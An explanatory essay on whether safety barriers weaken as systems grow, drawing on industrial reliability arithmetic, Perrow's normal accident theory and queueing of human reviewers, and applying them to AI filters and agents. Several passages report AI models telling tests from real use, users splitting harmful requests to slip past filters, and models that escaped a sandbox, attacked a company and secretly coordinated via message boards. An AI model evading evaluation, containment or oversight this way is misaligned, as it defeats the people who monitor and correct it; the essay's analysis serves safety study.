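# Whether safety barriers hold as systems grow, and whether small-scale safety evidence transfers

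## What does it mean for a safety barrier to weaken as a system grows?

A safety barrier is anything people put in place to stop a hazard from causing harm. Examples include a relief valve on a boiler, a smoke alarm, a pharmacist's second look at a prescription, and the training that makes a chatbot refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. Industrial engineers worked with the idea for decades without agreeing on a definition. Sklet (2006), in *Safety barriers*, compared how different industries used the term and proposed that it cover all physical and non-physical means "planned to prevent, control, or mitigate undesired events or accidents". Sklet distinguishes barriers from things that only influence how well they work, so a gas detector is a barrier but its regular testing is not.

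Engineers usually design and test a safety barrier at one scale, and operators then use it at another. Chemical plants add vessels and raise their throughput. AI companies test a model on thousands of queries and then release it to a billion people. Whether the protection survives such growth depends partly on the facts and partly on what "survives" means, because accidents can increase without the barriers getting worse.

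### A vessel and its barriers

In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), engineers multiply the frequency of a dangerous event by the chance that each barrier against it fails. *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA* (Beedle, 2020) applies this method to a vessel of hydrocarbon liquid that bursts if it overfills and the pressure has no way out. One cause of overfilling is operator error during start-up. Operators start the vessel twice a year and make the error one time in ten, so they overfill it 0.2 times a year on average.

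Three barriers can then prevent the overfill from causing a burst. An alarm prompts the operator to act, and this fails one time in ten. An automatic pressure controller opens a vent, and this also fails one time in ten. A relief valve, the last resort, fails one time in a hundred. Multiplying gives 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00002 bursts a year, or one in 50,000 years.

Each overfill is a *demand*, an occasion on which a barrier has to act, and the fractions are *probabilities of failure on demand*. *Exposure* is the total number of occasions for failure, here the number of start-ups.

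*Load* is how much a barrier has to handle relative to its capacity. Beedle's figure for the relief valve assumes that engineers sized it correctly for an overfill. If the plant later installs faster pumps, the valve may open correctly and still let out too little. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists badly managed changes to plant or process among the reasons relief systems have too little capacity. Sklet similarly distinguishes a barrier's reliability from its effectiveness. An emergency valve with an internal leak may close every time and still let gas past. A probability of failure on demand therefore describes only part of a barrier's performance, unless "failure" includes doing too little.

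*Coupling* is how quickly and directly a change in one part affects others. Beedle's vessel has a second cause of overfilling, a fault in the level controller, which occurs 0.1 times a year. The alarm takes its signal from that controller, so it gives no protection against this fault. The pressure controller runs on the same control system, and the method's strict rules don't count it as protection either. Only the relief valve is left, with a 0.01 chance of failing, so the expected rate is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 bursts a year. The controller fault is half as frequent as operator error but causes fifty times as many bursts. Beedle thinks the strict rule is too harsh on the pressure controller, since a fault that disables both controllers is very unlikely if they sit on separate circuit cards. The alarm is a clearer example of coupling because it depends directly on the faulty controller.

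The time available to correct a fault also matters. Many instruments drift slowly out of calibration, and Beedle notes that operators often have ample time to notice and correct the drift. A sudden fault doesn't allow that time, so the coupling is tight. Perrow (2012) argues in *Getting to Catastrophe* that tight coupling lets small local failures cascade through a whole system.

### The same barriers in AI

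A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage one small piece at a time. Developers train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. It usually picks its words partly at random, so the same query can get different answers. An AI agent is a language model with tools and permission to use them. It can run code, search the web or send messages, and it works through a task in many steps, each of which builds on the last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes agents as riskier than chatbots because they act on their own, which gives people less chance to step in before a failure does harm.

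Developers stack barriers around these systems much as Beedle's engineers do around the vessel. An input filter, often a smaller model, screens the query. The main model is trained to refuse harmful requests. An output filter screens the answer. Agents may also need human approval for actions such as making a payment or deleting files. In this setting, a demand is a query or action that would lead to harm if every barrier failed, and most queries are not demands.

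The parallel is good but not perfect. Sklet describes an active barrier as a sensor, a decision and an action. A filter fits that description easily, because it reads the text, scores it and blocks it. A trained refusal fits less well because all three happen inside the model that would otherwise write the harmful answer, much as the alarm depends on the faulty controller. A query that disguises its purpose can prevent the refusal while leaving the model able to answer. Human approval is closer to Beedle's operator and has the same weakness, because a person can carefully read only a limited number of requests an hour.

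Before release, developers put test queries to the model and check the outputs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day. They give two reasons why a model can pass such a test and still fail in use. Real users may ask different kinds of things from the testers, which is a change in *operating conditions*, meaning the inputs, environment and pattern of use. Or users may ask the same kinds of things in far greater numbers, and so run into rare failures that the test was too small to catch. Even a query that the model usually refuses can sometimes produce useful instructions when repeated.

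In practice, as the volume of requests rises, what people ask for tends to change too. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence*, a company post from July 2026, reports that the company has more than one billion active users. Six months after signing up, people send roughly 50 percent more messages a day and use ChatGPT for about twice as many kinds of work.

A safety finding *transfers* if it remains true at another scale or in another setting. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes an aviation case in which a finding did not transfer. Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner and argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker aircraft was sufficient evidence. The airliner version differed in important ways that nobody told the pilots about, and a series of fatal accidents followed. The evidence failed to transfer even without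 an increase in scale. Kroll and colleagues conclude more generally that good test results for a component, including a large AI model, are necessary but do not establish safety, because accidents can happen while every component meets its specification. This is a reason not to rely on component tests alone, but it leaves open how much they contribute to a larger safety case.

### Three effects of growth

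Suppose an industry runs 5,000 vessels like Beedle's for ten years. At 0.2 start-up errors per vessel per year, there are 10,000 overfills. Without the pressure controller, which we leave out for simplicity, the alarm and the relief valve together fail once in 1,000 overfills. Ten vessels therefore burst during the decade, each in a separate accident. The industry then grows tenfold, and 100,000 overfills occur in the next decade.

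If nothing else changes, 100 vessels burst, ten times as many as before, even though every barrier works just as well.

Suppose instead that the companies hire fewer operators per vessel as they grow. Each operator now watches several times as many vessels and misses three alarms in ten, up from one in ten. Both barriers now fail in three of every 1,000 overfills, and 300 vessels burst.

Or suppose staffing keeps pace and the overall rate stays at one in 1,000, but the new sites save money by connecting many vessels to one relief line. The line blocks while a whole site is starting up, and 40 vessels burst in one afternoon. The other 60 bursts of the decade happen one at a time. The total is still 100, but the worst accident is now 40 times as large, although use has grown only tenfold.

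| | Overfills | Bursts | Bursts per 1,000 overfills | Vessels lost in the worst accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before growth | 10,000 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| After growth, constant failure rate | 100,000 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| After growth, rising failure rate | 100,000 | 300 | 3 | 1 |
| After growth, failures that coincide | 100,000 | 100 | 1 | 40 |

Barriers have weakened only if the failure rate rises or the failures coincide. The blocked relief line is a *common-cause failure*, in which one shared cause defeats several barriers. A *cascade*, in which one failure overloads or disables the next part and that part fails in turn, can have the same effect. Someone who counts only bursts cannot distinguish the shared relief line from harmless proportional growth, or tell whether the failure rate is rising without also knowing the number of overfills. Much confusion about whether technology is getting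 more dangerous comes from missing one of these two numbers.

A barrier with a constant failure rate can still become inadequate as a system grows. Beedle points out that the risk limits HSE publishes for workers apply to all the hazards a person faces together, not to each vessel separately. If a site doubles the number of vessels around the same workers, each vessel has to become twice as safe to keep those workers within the same limit.

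For some harms, a single failure is too many. If each query has a probability p of producing the harm, and queries are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n queries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the problem. Even if the barrier stays equally strong, the chance of at least one failure rises to about 63 percent over a million queries, and over a billion there will be around 1,000 failures. In reality, p varies widely between queries, and Jones and colleagues find that much of the risk often comes from the few queries where p is highest.

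### Kinds of scale

The vessels grew in number, but systems grow in other ways too, and these strain barriers differently.

Physical size changes how much harm each failure does. A larger vessel holds more fuel, so a burst is worse even if bursts are no more frequent, and the relief valve has to pass more liquid. Greater volume of use need not change any single demand on the barrier. If conditions stay the same, it multiplies the number of demands and the expected number of failures by the same factor.

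As a system gains connected parts, the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. Ten parts form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Engineers who test each part separately don't test how any of these pairs interact.

Model capability has no real counterpart in the vessel, and it can lower or raise the risk. A more capable model may detect a disguised harmful request that a weaker one would have answered, but if its refusal fails, it can give more dangerous help. Greater capability may also make tests less reliable because a model, unlike a vessel, can behave differently when it is being tested. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, which could leave dangerous capabilities undetected.

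Task length matters mostly for agents. If an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of a harmful mistake at each step, and the steps are independent, a task of 100 steps goes wrong nearly 10 percent of the time. The steps probably aren't independent, though, since an early mistake can affect everything after it. Longer exchanges also give people more opportunities to seek harmful outputs. The same experts report that users can sometimes get them by breaking a request into smaller steps. A filter that checks each message separately may not block any of these steps.

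This is why evidence about one kind of scale is of little use for judging another. A billion safe replies to single questions would be strong evidence that a barrier holds at high volume, at least for questions of that sort, but weak evidence about an agent that works all day on one task alongside fifty other agents, because the demands, the conditions and the coupling are all different.

### Strain and learning

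There are good reasons to expect growth to strain barriers. Valves and human attention both have limited capacity, and Sklet's survey lists as one requirement for a good barrier that changes to the main system must not exceed the barrier's capacity. Expansion often adds connections, and wide use brings new kinds of demand and more people looking for gaps in the barriers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the pace of AI development can push companies to put speed ahead of managing risk.

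But growth also supplies the means to improve barriers. A developer with a billion users will see failures that one with a thousand users would not. OpenAI writes that feedback from use helps shape its research, and in another post, *The work now within reach*, that revenue from growing adoption pays for further research and infrastructure. These are the company's own claims about its business, and the revenue can fund capability as easily as safeguards.

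A larger site gives engineers more evidence about how often its equipment fails. Beedle's paper starts from the standard assumption that a control loop, meaning a controller with its sensor and valve, fails dangerously 0.1 times a year. At a single vessel, engineers might wait a decade to see one such failure, and could hardly tell whether the figure was right. On a site with 200 loops, the same figure implies a dangerous failure every couple of weeks. Beedle doubts that operators see failures that often, and concludes from informal checks that the standard figure is generally on the pessimistic side. Regular use can also expose hidden faults. If operators routinely vent the vessel through the pressure controller every six weeks, they are likely to discover a broken controller before an emergency depends on it. Beedle calculates that the controller's probability of failure on demand then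 drops from 0.1 to about 0.01.

Growth also does not have to tighten coupling. Although Perrow is not optimistic about large systems, he argues that designers can divide them into modules so that a failure in one does not spread to the rest.

Which tendency is stronger probably depends on whether people notice the failures, whether the early ones are small enough to survive, and whether repairs arrive faster than new load. AI developers may be less likely to notice failures than chemical companies are, because a burst vessel is obvious, while a harmful answer in a private conversation may never come to the developer's attention. AI is in some ways easier to repair. A plant owner has to refit valves one at a time, while a company that hosts its own model can correct it for all users at once, though it can't correct copies that people have already downloaded. A faulty correction would also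 reach all users at once.

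## Are accidents inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems?

Experience helps people fix the failures they have seen or can imagine. The sociologist Perrow became known for arguing that some systems will also fail in ways nobody has imagined. In *Normal Accidents* (1984, revised 1999), he argues that engineers cannot prevent such failures by adding more warnings and safeguards, and that these may create new kinds of accident.

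Perrow defines a *normal accident*, or system accident, as one in which several failures interact in an unforeseen way. By "normal" he means that such accidents are characteristic of the system, not that they are frequent. He compares them to death, which is normal although each person dies only once.

### Perrow's argument

Perrow's 2001 encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* starts from the premise that nothing people build is perfect. The design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and environment can all be faulty. Designers know this, so they add backups, buffers and alarms, which usually work.

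Safety barriers work less well in a system with high *interactive complexity*, where parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot readily see. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage of a process to warm another, so a fault can show up somewhere that seems unrelated. Two or more small failures can then combine in a way that no designer or training course has covered. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, explains why such combinations are plausible. The odds against any particular coincidence of trivial faults may be a billion to one, but a reactor has millions of interacting parts and billions of possible coincidences, so a few are almost bound to happen. We can't tell from this how many of those coincidences are dangerous, though presumably most are harmless.

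Operators can keep a surprise from becoming an accident if they have time to understand it. Tight coupling removes that time. The process cannot wait, its steps have a fixed order, and the only spare capacity is what designers thought to include. Perrow concludes that in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, some combination of failures will eventually get past the safeguards, however hard people try to prevent it. He wants society to abandon, scale back or completely redesign such systems where an accident could kill hundreds at once.

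He sorts systems by the two properties:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing | Universities, research firms |

A dam is tightly coupled because one failing part brings down others, but engineers can understand what is happening even when they can't stop it. A university has many unexpected interactions, but it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or delay a bad decision. Perrow expects system accidents mainly in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In other systems, he expects mostly component failure accidents, which he considers far more common and preventable.

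A system's complexity and coupling can change over time. Air traffic control became more loosely coupled once controllers had separation rules and narrow routes. Growth can have the opposite effect. According to Perrow, American power companies took their reactor design from the navy and enlarged it to an unsafe size to save money. The navy's reactors, he says, were smaller and did not have to produce huge amounts of power continuously. If he is right, the navy's good experience was weak evidence that the larger plants would be safe.

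### Three Mile Island

Perrow's model case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In Downer's retelling, it began when moisture leaking from a blocked water filter tripped valves and cut off cold water to the cooling system. A backup supply should have taken over, but its valves were closed. A control room light indicated this, but a tag hanging from a switch above hid the light.

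The reactor's own cooling circuit then overheated, and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let the pressure out and stuck open, so coolant kept escaping, while an indicator led operators to think that the valve had closed. (Downer writes that the valve failed to open, but the coolant escaped because it failed to close.)

Operators next cut back the high-pressure injection, which was pumping emergency water into the reactor, as Perrow points out they had been trained to do. Pockets of steam in the circuit were producing misleading readings, a possibility he says the designers had not conceived of. Over half of the core melted. He credits saving the rest to a newcomer who arrived about two hours into the accident and saw what the others had missed.

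Perrow counts four failures in the accident. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. The accident illustrates his mechanism well, but it can't also serve as a test of his theory, because he developed the theory from it.

The famous disasters that followed Perrow's book don't confirm his theory either. He writes that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill were not true system accidents, because designers, managers and workers made large and avoidable mistakes.

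### Extra safeguards and the question of who decides

Some safeguards have caused the accidents they were meant to prevent. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where engineers had installed a piece of zirconium as an extra safety feature. In 1966 the piece broke off and blocked the coolant, and the core partly melted. Backups can also make people overconfident. Managers launched *Challenger* in cold weather partly because they trusted a second rubber seal to hold if the first one failed, but the first seal's failure caused the second to fail too.

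Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's point about redundancy but object that he treats it as the only way to make a system safer. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove connections, or shape plugs so that they can't be connected wrongly. These measures often make a system simpler. Redundancy works where parts fail randomly and independently, but it offers little protection against design mistakes.

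Perrow also sees a conflict over who should control complex, tightly coupled systems. Complex systems need decentralised control, because the people closest to the equipment are best placed to make sense of a strange combination of small faults. But tightly coupled systems need centralised control, because the response has to be fast and only people at the top of the organisation see the whole system. He thinks having both is difficult, and perhaps impossible.

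Aircraft carriers seem to avoid accidents despite being complex and tightly coupled. The navy has a strict chain of command, yet even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, explain that this works because the sailor can only choose the safe option, usually in nearly empty airspace. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may fly towards another aircraft that is taking off on a crossing runway. Giving individuals the authority to stop an operation is therefore much easier where stopping is always safe.

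### High-reliability organisations

Todd La Porte, Paula Consolini and Karlene Roberts thought Perrow was too pessimistic. They studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, including two aircraft carriers and American air traffic control, and found that these shared deep technical expertise, a high priority on safety, close attention to small problems, and backups for both machines and people. Under their high-reliability theory, good organisation can prevent even system accidents.

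Roberts proposed identifying high-reliability organisations by asking how many times they could have failed catastrophically but did not. If the answer is in the tens of thousands, the organisation qualifies. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any hazardous organisation would pass this test, because one can imagine a possible failure every second of the day. They prefer to compare accidents per unit of activity, and by that measure aircraft carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate.

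These systems are also probably not the kind Perrow had in mind. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits the handovers between them and keeps aircraft far enough apart that controllers can correct their mistakes. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes. La Porte and Consolini themselves wrote that the organisations they studied had "nearly full knowledge" of the technical side of their work, which makes unforeseen interactions unlikely. Dulac and colleagues conclude that the good safety records of these systems seem to support Perrow.

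Studying only safe organisations also creates a selection problem, because researchers can't tell whether unsafe ones have the same habits. Leveson and colleagues add that the carriers and controllers, unlike most companies, had stable technology and few goals that competed with safety.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared both theories with the record of American nuclear weapons and found that Perrow's fitted better. *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014) recounts several known near misses. In November 1979, the North American air defence command mistook an exercise tape for a real attack. The following June, a faulty computer chip at the same command produced a false report of a massive Soviet missile launch. In 1961, a bomber over North Carolina released two nuclear bombs, and a single low-voltage switch stopped one of them from detonating after its other safety systems had failed.

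Sagan's conference abstract, *Limits of safety*, gives three reasons for such events. Adding safety devices to a complex organisation often produces hidden shared failures, tight coupling spreads these failures quickly, and members protect their own interests, which limits what the organisation learns. As an example of such interests, Borrie describes how the Air Force in the 1970s resisted proposals for extra safety devices in warheads because it wanted to spend the money on new weapons.

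The alarming near misses don't settle whether accidents are inevitable. Leveson and colleagues observe that they could be read as evidence of luck or of strong defences, since no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than sixty years. To decide, we would need to know how often only one barrier had prevented a detonation, and governments publish little about this. Sagan puts the burden of proof on those who predict indefinite safety. That is sensible when one failure could destroy a city, but it isn't evidence that such a failure will happen.

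### Which accidents does the theory explain?

In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins argues that the theory applies to very few accidents, defines its terms too loosely, is of little use for policy and is wrong in some crucial respects.

Perrow agrees that system accidents are rare but argues that a rare accident still matters if it is large enough. This seems right, although it means his theory can't guide most safety work.

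The complaint about vague terms is harder to answer. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, Perrow admits that he may have used a rough idea of how often some systems had accidents to judge how complex and coupled they were. If so, the classification can't explain those accident rates. He suggested using stricter definitions to test it on other systems, and later researchers have tried this at chemical plants and refineries.

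Hopkins also criticises attempts, such as Sagan's, to extend the theory with ideas about power and group interests. Perrow welcomes these additions, but Hopkins thinks they replace the theory. Hopkins has a point, because if a company leaves a known fault unrepaired to protect a manager's budget, we don't need complexity or coupling to explain the accident.

Leveson and colleagues add that Perrow's categories predict accident rates poorly. Commercial aircraft are in his most dangerous cell but have a very low accident rate. They also say he puts manufacturing in the safest cell, although refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. This second example is weaker, because Perrow's chart lists chemical plants separately from manufacturing, among the complex and tightly coupled systems.

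Their more important objection is that Perrow assigns complexity and coupling to whole industries, although both are properties of a design. Two nuclear plants can differ a great deal in both. Perrow partly concedes this when he describes Canadian reactors as reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones, though far less efficient.

### Safety as a control problem

Leveson and colleagues argue that both sides of this debate confuse safety with reliability. Reliability is the probability that a part does what its specification requires. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses, and a system can have either without the other.

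The Mars Polar Lander crashed even though its parts were reliable. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief false signal, which engineers knew was normal. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines, as its specification required. Making each part more reliable would not have prevented the crash, because the designers had overlooked how the parts would interact.

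Leveson therefore treats accidents as failures of control. Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists four things a human or machine controller needs: a goal that includes safety limits, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and an accurate model of how it behaves. At Three Mile Island, operators had the goal and the means to act, but they could not see that the relief valve was open, and their model of the reactor left out the pockets of steam. This description gives engineers something to fix even if they could never have predicted the exact sequence of failures.

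Dulac and colleagues make a similar point about lifeboats, which save passengers without anyone having to predict every way a ship can sink. This is a strong reply to the idea that unforeseen combinations make safety impossible, but someone still has to think of the hazard, though not necessarily its causes, and there must be time to reach the lifeboats. Leveson and colleagues acknowledge that simple, loosely coupled designs are often less efficient, so companies have a reason to avoid them.

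### What does "inevitable" mean?

AHRQ's *Normal Accidents*, a summary from the American government's healthcare research agency, describes Perrow as saying that a major accident becomes more probable over time, "regardless of steps taken to increase safety". The probability rises over time for almost any hazard, because a small, steady risk accumulates over the years, as it does over many queries to a model. At 1 percent a year, an accident is 63 percent likely within a century and almost certain within a thousand years. This is as true of a simple dam as of a nuclear plant, so it can't be what distinguishes Perrow's complex, tightly coupled systems.

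It also fails if the risk keeps falling fast enough. Suppose a plant has a 1 percent chance of an accident in its first year, and engineers halve the risk every year after that. The yearly risks add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 percent, so the chance that the plant ever has an accident is no more than 2 percent. But if the number of plants also doubles every year, the industry faces a steady risk of about 1 percent a year, and an accident eventually becomes almost certain. To prevent this, the risk per plant has to fall faster than the number of plants grows.

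"Inevitable" means more than "probable over a long enough time" only if complexity and tight coupling create a minimum risk that no safeguard can remove. Perrow's argument makes it plausible that this minimum is above zero, but doesn't establish how high it is. The level matters because a plant that averages one accident in 100,000 years has only a 0.1 percent chance of an accident in a century. Perrow also says that almost all systems that started out complex and tightly coupled have become less so, which lowers the minimum.

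Not every accident becomes a catastrophe. After a gas leak killed thousands in Bhopal, the US government calculated that American plants had had 17 releases with similar potential in 20 years. None became another Bhopal, because other conditions were missing, such as the right wind or people living nearby who had no warning.

Downer defends a different sense of "inevitable", in which nobody can predict the accident because, until it happens, its causes look just like countless harmless faults. Kroll and colleagues disagree, arguing that people usually knew of the risks before a disaster and failed to act on them. Perrow also considers several of their examples avoidable, including Chernobyl and *Challenger*. The two sides do disagree about Three Mile Island, which Kroll and colleagues blame on scattered knowledge about the state of maintenance. Both may be partly right, because most of the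 individual failures there had happened before, but never in that combination.

### Applying the theory to AI

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, described AI models of the time as highly complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems connected several models. They expected coupling to tighten and argued that a normal accident was only a matter of time. They were also concerned that almost anyone can obtain a model and that models work only up to a certain level of accuracy. They claimed that Chernobyl unfolded much as Perrow had described, although Perrow does not count it as a system accident.

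Their observation about coupling is now out of date, since agents routinely call other software and sometimes one another. Their proposed remedy, which has held up better, was for a language model controlling a car to ask the user to confirm an action before carrying it out. The added pause loosens the coupling. How much this helps depends on whether the user has the time and knowledge to judge the request.

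In July 2026, OpenAI announced that two of its models had escaped from a sandbox, a closed testing environment, and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies Perrow's term "normal accident" to the incident and reports that the agents had secretly communicated through message boards. The escape was a failure of containment, but that alone doesn't make it a normal accident. Podvig (2014), writing about nuclear weapons, warned that people often apply Perrow's ideas arbitrarily to anything complicated enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise cautions that applying his ideas to a particular AI deployment requires an account of the interactions involved.

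In Perrow's cases, small failures in parts such as valves coincide by chance. An agent trying to get around an obstacle can search for weaknesses to exploit together, so it may quickly find a combination that would almost never arise by accident. Perrow's theory probably understates this danger. But developers can look for such behaviour in advance, which makes it less mysterious than a true normal accident.

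*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) draws on Perrow but puts more weight on a gradual process in which an organisation breaks a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and the violation comes to seem normal. This danger is plausible in a fast-moving industry, but the diagnosis differs from Perrow's because managers can enforce a rule they already have.

Kroll and colleagues argue more broadly that AI safety research concentrates on components and neglects the system around them. Their criticism covers alignment training, benchmarks, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and filters. One of their examples is a model that American healthcare providers used to select patients for extra care. It used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill a patient was. Because less money is spent on Black patients with equivalent conditions, the model underestimated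 their needs. Testing how well it predicted costs would not have revealed the problem.

*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that both normal accident theory and high-reliability theory neglect the earlier stage in which armed forces acquire software, often from contractors and with limited input from the soldiers who will use it.

The complaint about components goes too far if it implies that testing them tells us little, since a developer who doesn't know how often a filter fails can hardly estimate how often the whole system will. Kroll and colleagues also include monitoring after release among the technical approaches they criticise, but it covers a model together with its real users. Leveson's framework offers one way to study the wider system before something goes wrong. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) uses a method based on that framework to map how public AI systems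 are governed, including the officials who can overrule them and the channels for complaints.

Policy advice has changed as the subject has shifted to AI. Perrow wanted society to abandon or redesign the most dangerous systems, while Bianchi and colleagues say that abandoning AI is not an option. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) says that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life and argues for planning to absorb them. Such planning is reasonable for incidents from which a society can recover, but Perrow's harsher advice was for systems in which a single accident could be a catastrophe.

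## What happens to a barrier when it is called on more often?

Perrow's theory is about combinations of failures that nobody expects. Growth also predictably gives each barrier more work. How well a barrier handles the extra work depends largely on whether its capacity is limited. A shutdown valve that closes ten times a year instead of once suffers some extra wear but is otherwise unaffected, whereas a person who reviews ten times as many requests has a tenth of the time for each.

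### A device with a hidden fault

Many safety devices sit idle most of the time. A shutdown valve can rust open, and nobody will notice until a technician tests it or an emergency requires it to close. Three numbers describe such a device: the rate at which it develops hidden faults (λ), the time between tests (T), and the number of demands a year (D).

Suppose λ is 0.02 a year, or one fault in 50 years, and technicians test the valve once a year and repair any fault at once. A fault is equally likely to appear at any time between tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the test interval T. The valve is therefore broken for a fraction λT/2 of the time, here 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01. This is its average probability of failure on demand, because a rare demand at a random moment has a 1 percent chance of occurring while the valve is broken. Tveit (2015), in *Safety Instrumented Systems operated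 in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, notes that the formula holds only if λT is much smaller than 1. If the valve faces one demand every ten years and has no other barrier behind it, the accident rate is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year.

This is the same multiplication that Beedle used for the vessel, and it overestimates accidents when demands are frequent. At ten demands a year, it gives 0.1 accidents a year, although the valve develops only 0.02 faults a year. That would be five accidents per fault, but a fault can cause only one if engineers repair the valve afterwards. A better formula must include that repair, so we assume that the first demand on a broken valve causes an accident, which exposes the fault.

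Each fault then leads to an accident only if a demand arrives before the next test. If demands come at random and u years remain until the test, the chance of this is 1 − e^(−Du). Averaging over every value of u between 0 and T, and multiplying by the fault rate, gives

accident rate = λ(1 − (1 − e^(−DT))/(DT))

When demands are rare, this is almost the same as D × λT/2. When they are very frequent, it approaches λ, because a demand follows nearly every fault before the next test. Tveit gives the same two limits. Industry standards mostly treat the two extremes separately, but *An Exact Formula for the Hazardous Event Frequency* (Zimmermann and Hildebrandt, 2024) derives a single formula for low, medium and high demand.

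| Demands a year | Accidents a year | Chance of an accident per demand | Accidents a year by simple multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00097 | 0.97% | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.0074 | 0.74% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.018 | 0.18% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.0198 | 0.02% | 1 |

A hundredfold rise in demands, from 0.1 to 10 a year, multiplies accidents by about 19. The risk per demand falls by four-fifths, even though the valve itself is no better, because a frequently used valve has usually worked recently, leaving little time for a new fault to develop. Someone who tracked only failures per demand would see steady improvement while accidents became more common.

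The number of demands is also hard to know in advance. In *The Unverifiable Demand Rate*, the safety consultancy exida points out that plant designers have to predict it before the plant runs. If real demands exceed the prediction, the accident rate can be almost ten times the tolerable limit even though the device meets its specification. If the designers of the valve above expected one demand in ten years and it faces one a year, accidents are nearly eight times as frequent as they planned for. The consultancy recommends that designers always assume at least one demand in ten years.

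### When use helps to find faults

Demands on a barrier can reveal its faults, but this helps little if they do so by causing accidents. Use improves safety when another barrier backs up the failed one, or when the demand is harmless. *Can Functional Tests Be Replaced By Inspection After Demands?* (Jin, Lundteigen and Rausand, 2011) discusses the blowout preventer, a stack of valves that closes off an oil well if oil or gas surges up it. Drilling crews also close parts of it in routine work, to hold the drill pipe. If those parts fail to close, the crew finds out without a blowout.

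A routine demand tests only the parts of a barrier that it uses. Holding the pipe does not show whether the closed preventer would leak under pressure. Jin and colleagues give another example, of three gas detectors, any two of which can raise the alarm. When the alarm sounds correctly, staff still don't know whether the third detector works, so successful use can hide the loss of a backup. Something similar probably happens with AI output filters, which are rarely tested in use if the model itself refuses almost every harmful request.

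Heavier use can reduce the total number of accidents if a barrier has a backup and is inspected carefully. Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015), in a conference paper with the same title as Tveit's thesis, simulated a system with two devices, either of which could prevent an accident alone. As demands became more frequent, the accident rate first rose and then fell, because demands exposed a fault in one device before the other failed too. If the plant kept running during repairs, the rate eventually rose again, since some demands arrived while both devices were unavailable. The fall was largest when scheduled tests were rare, and it seemed to disappear when they were very frequent. The fall also depends on staff recording each demand and checking both devices afterwards, even when nothing seems to have gone wrong.

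As demands become more frequent, relying on scheduled tests alone soon becomes impractical. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) gives the example of a system that releases gas to a flare and has a mechanical backup. The target is no more than one dangerous event in 10,000 years. With two demands a year, the main safety function can fail at most once in 200 demands, which requires about four tests a year. With twenty demands a year, the limit is once in 2,000, which requires 36 tests a year. Lundteigen and colleagues consider such frequent testing unrealistic because it interrupts the plant's work and wears out the equipment. They suggest combining regular tests with credit for successful responses to real demands.

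### Barriers with limited capacity

None of this arithmetic allows for a barrier that gets too busy, as a human reviewer can. The simplest model of a queue shows what happens near the limit. It has one reviewer, requests that arrive at random, and reviews that vary in length. The average time from request to answer is then

time to an answer = average review time ÷ (1 − utilisation)

where utilisation is the fraction of the time that the reviewer is busy. At 50 percent utilisation an answer takes 2 review times, at 90 percent it takes 10, and at 99 percent it takes 100.

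Suppose a reviewer takes one minute on average to review a request. With 54 requests an hour, people wait an average of ten minutes for an answer. With 59.4 an hour, only 10 percent more, they wait an hour and 40 minutes. The reviewer needs spare time to clear the backlog after each burst of requests, and the extra requests have cut that spare time from 10 percent of the hour to 1 percent. At 60 or more requests an hour, the queue and the average wait keep growing.

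These are long-run averages, so a busy half hour will not produce a wait of 100 minutes. Large teams also answer much faster than single reviewers. In the same model, ten reviewers who share one queue and are busy 90 percent of the time answer in about 1.7 minutes on average, because a request waits only if all ten are occupied. An organisation that grows and hires in proportion can therefore answer faster than before.

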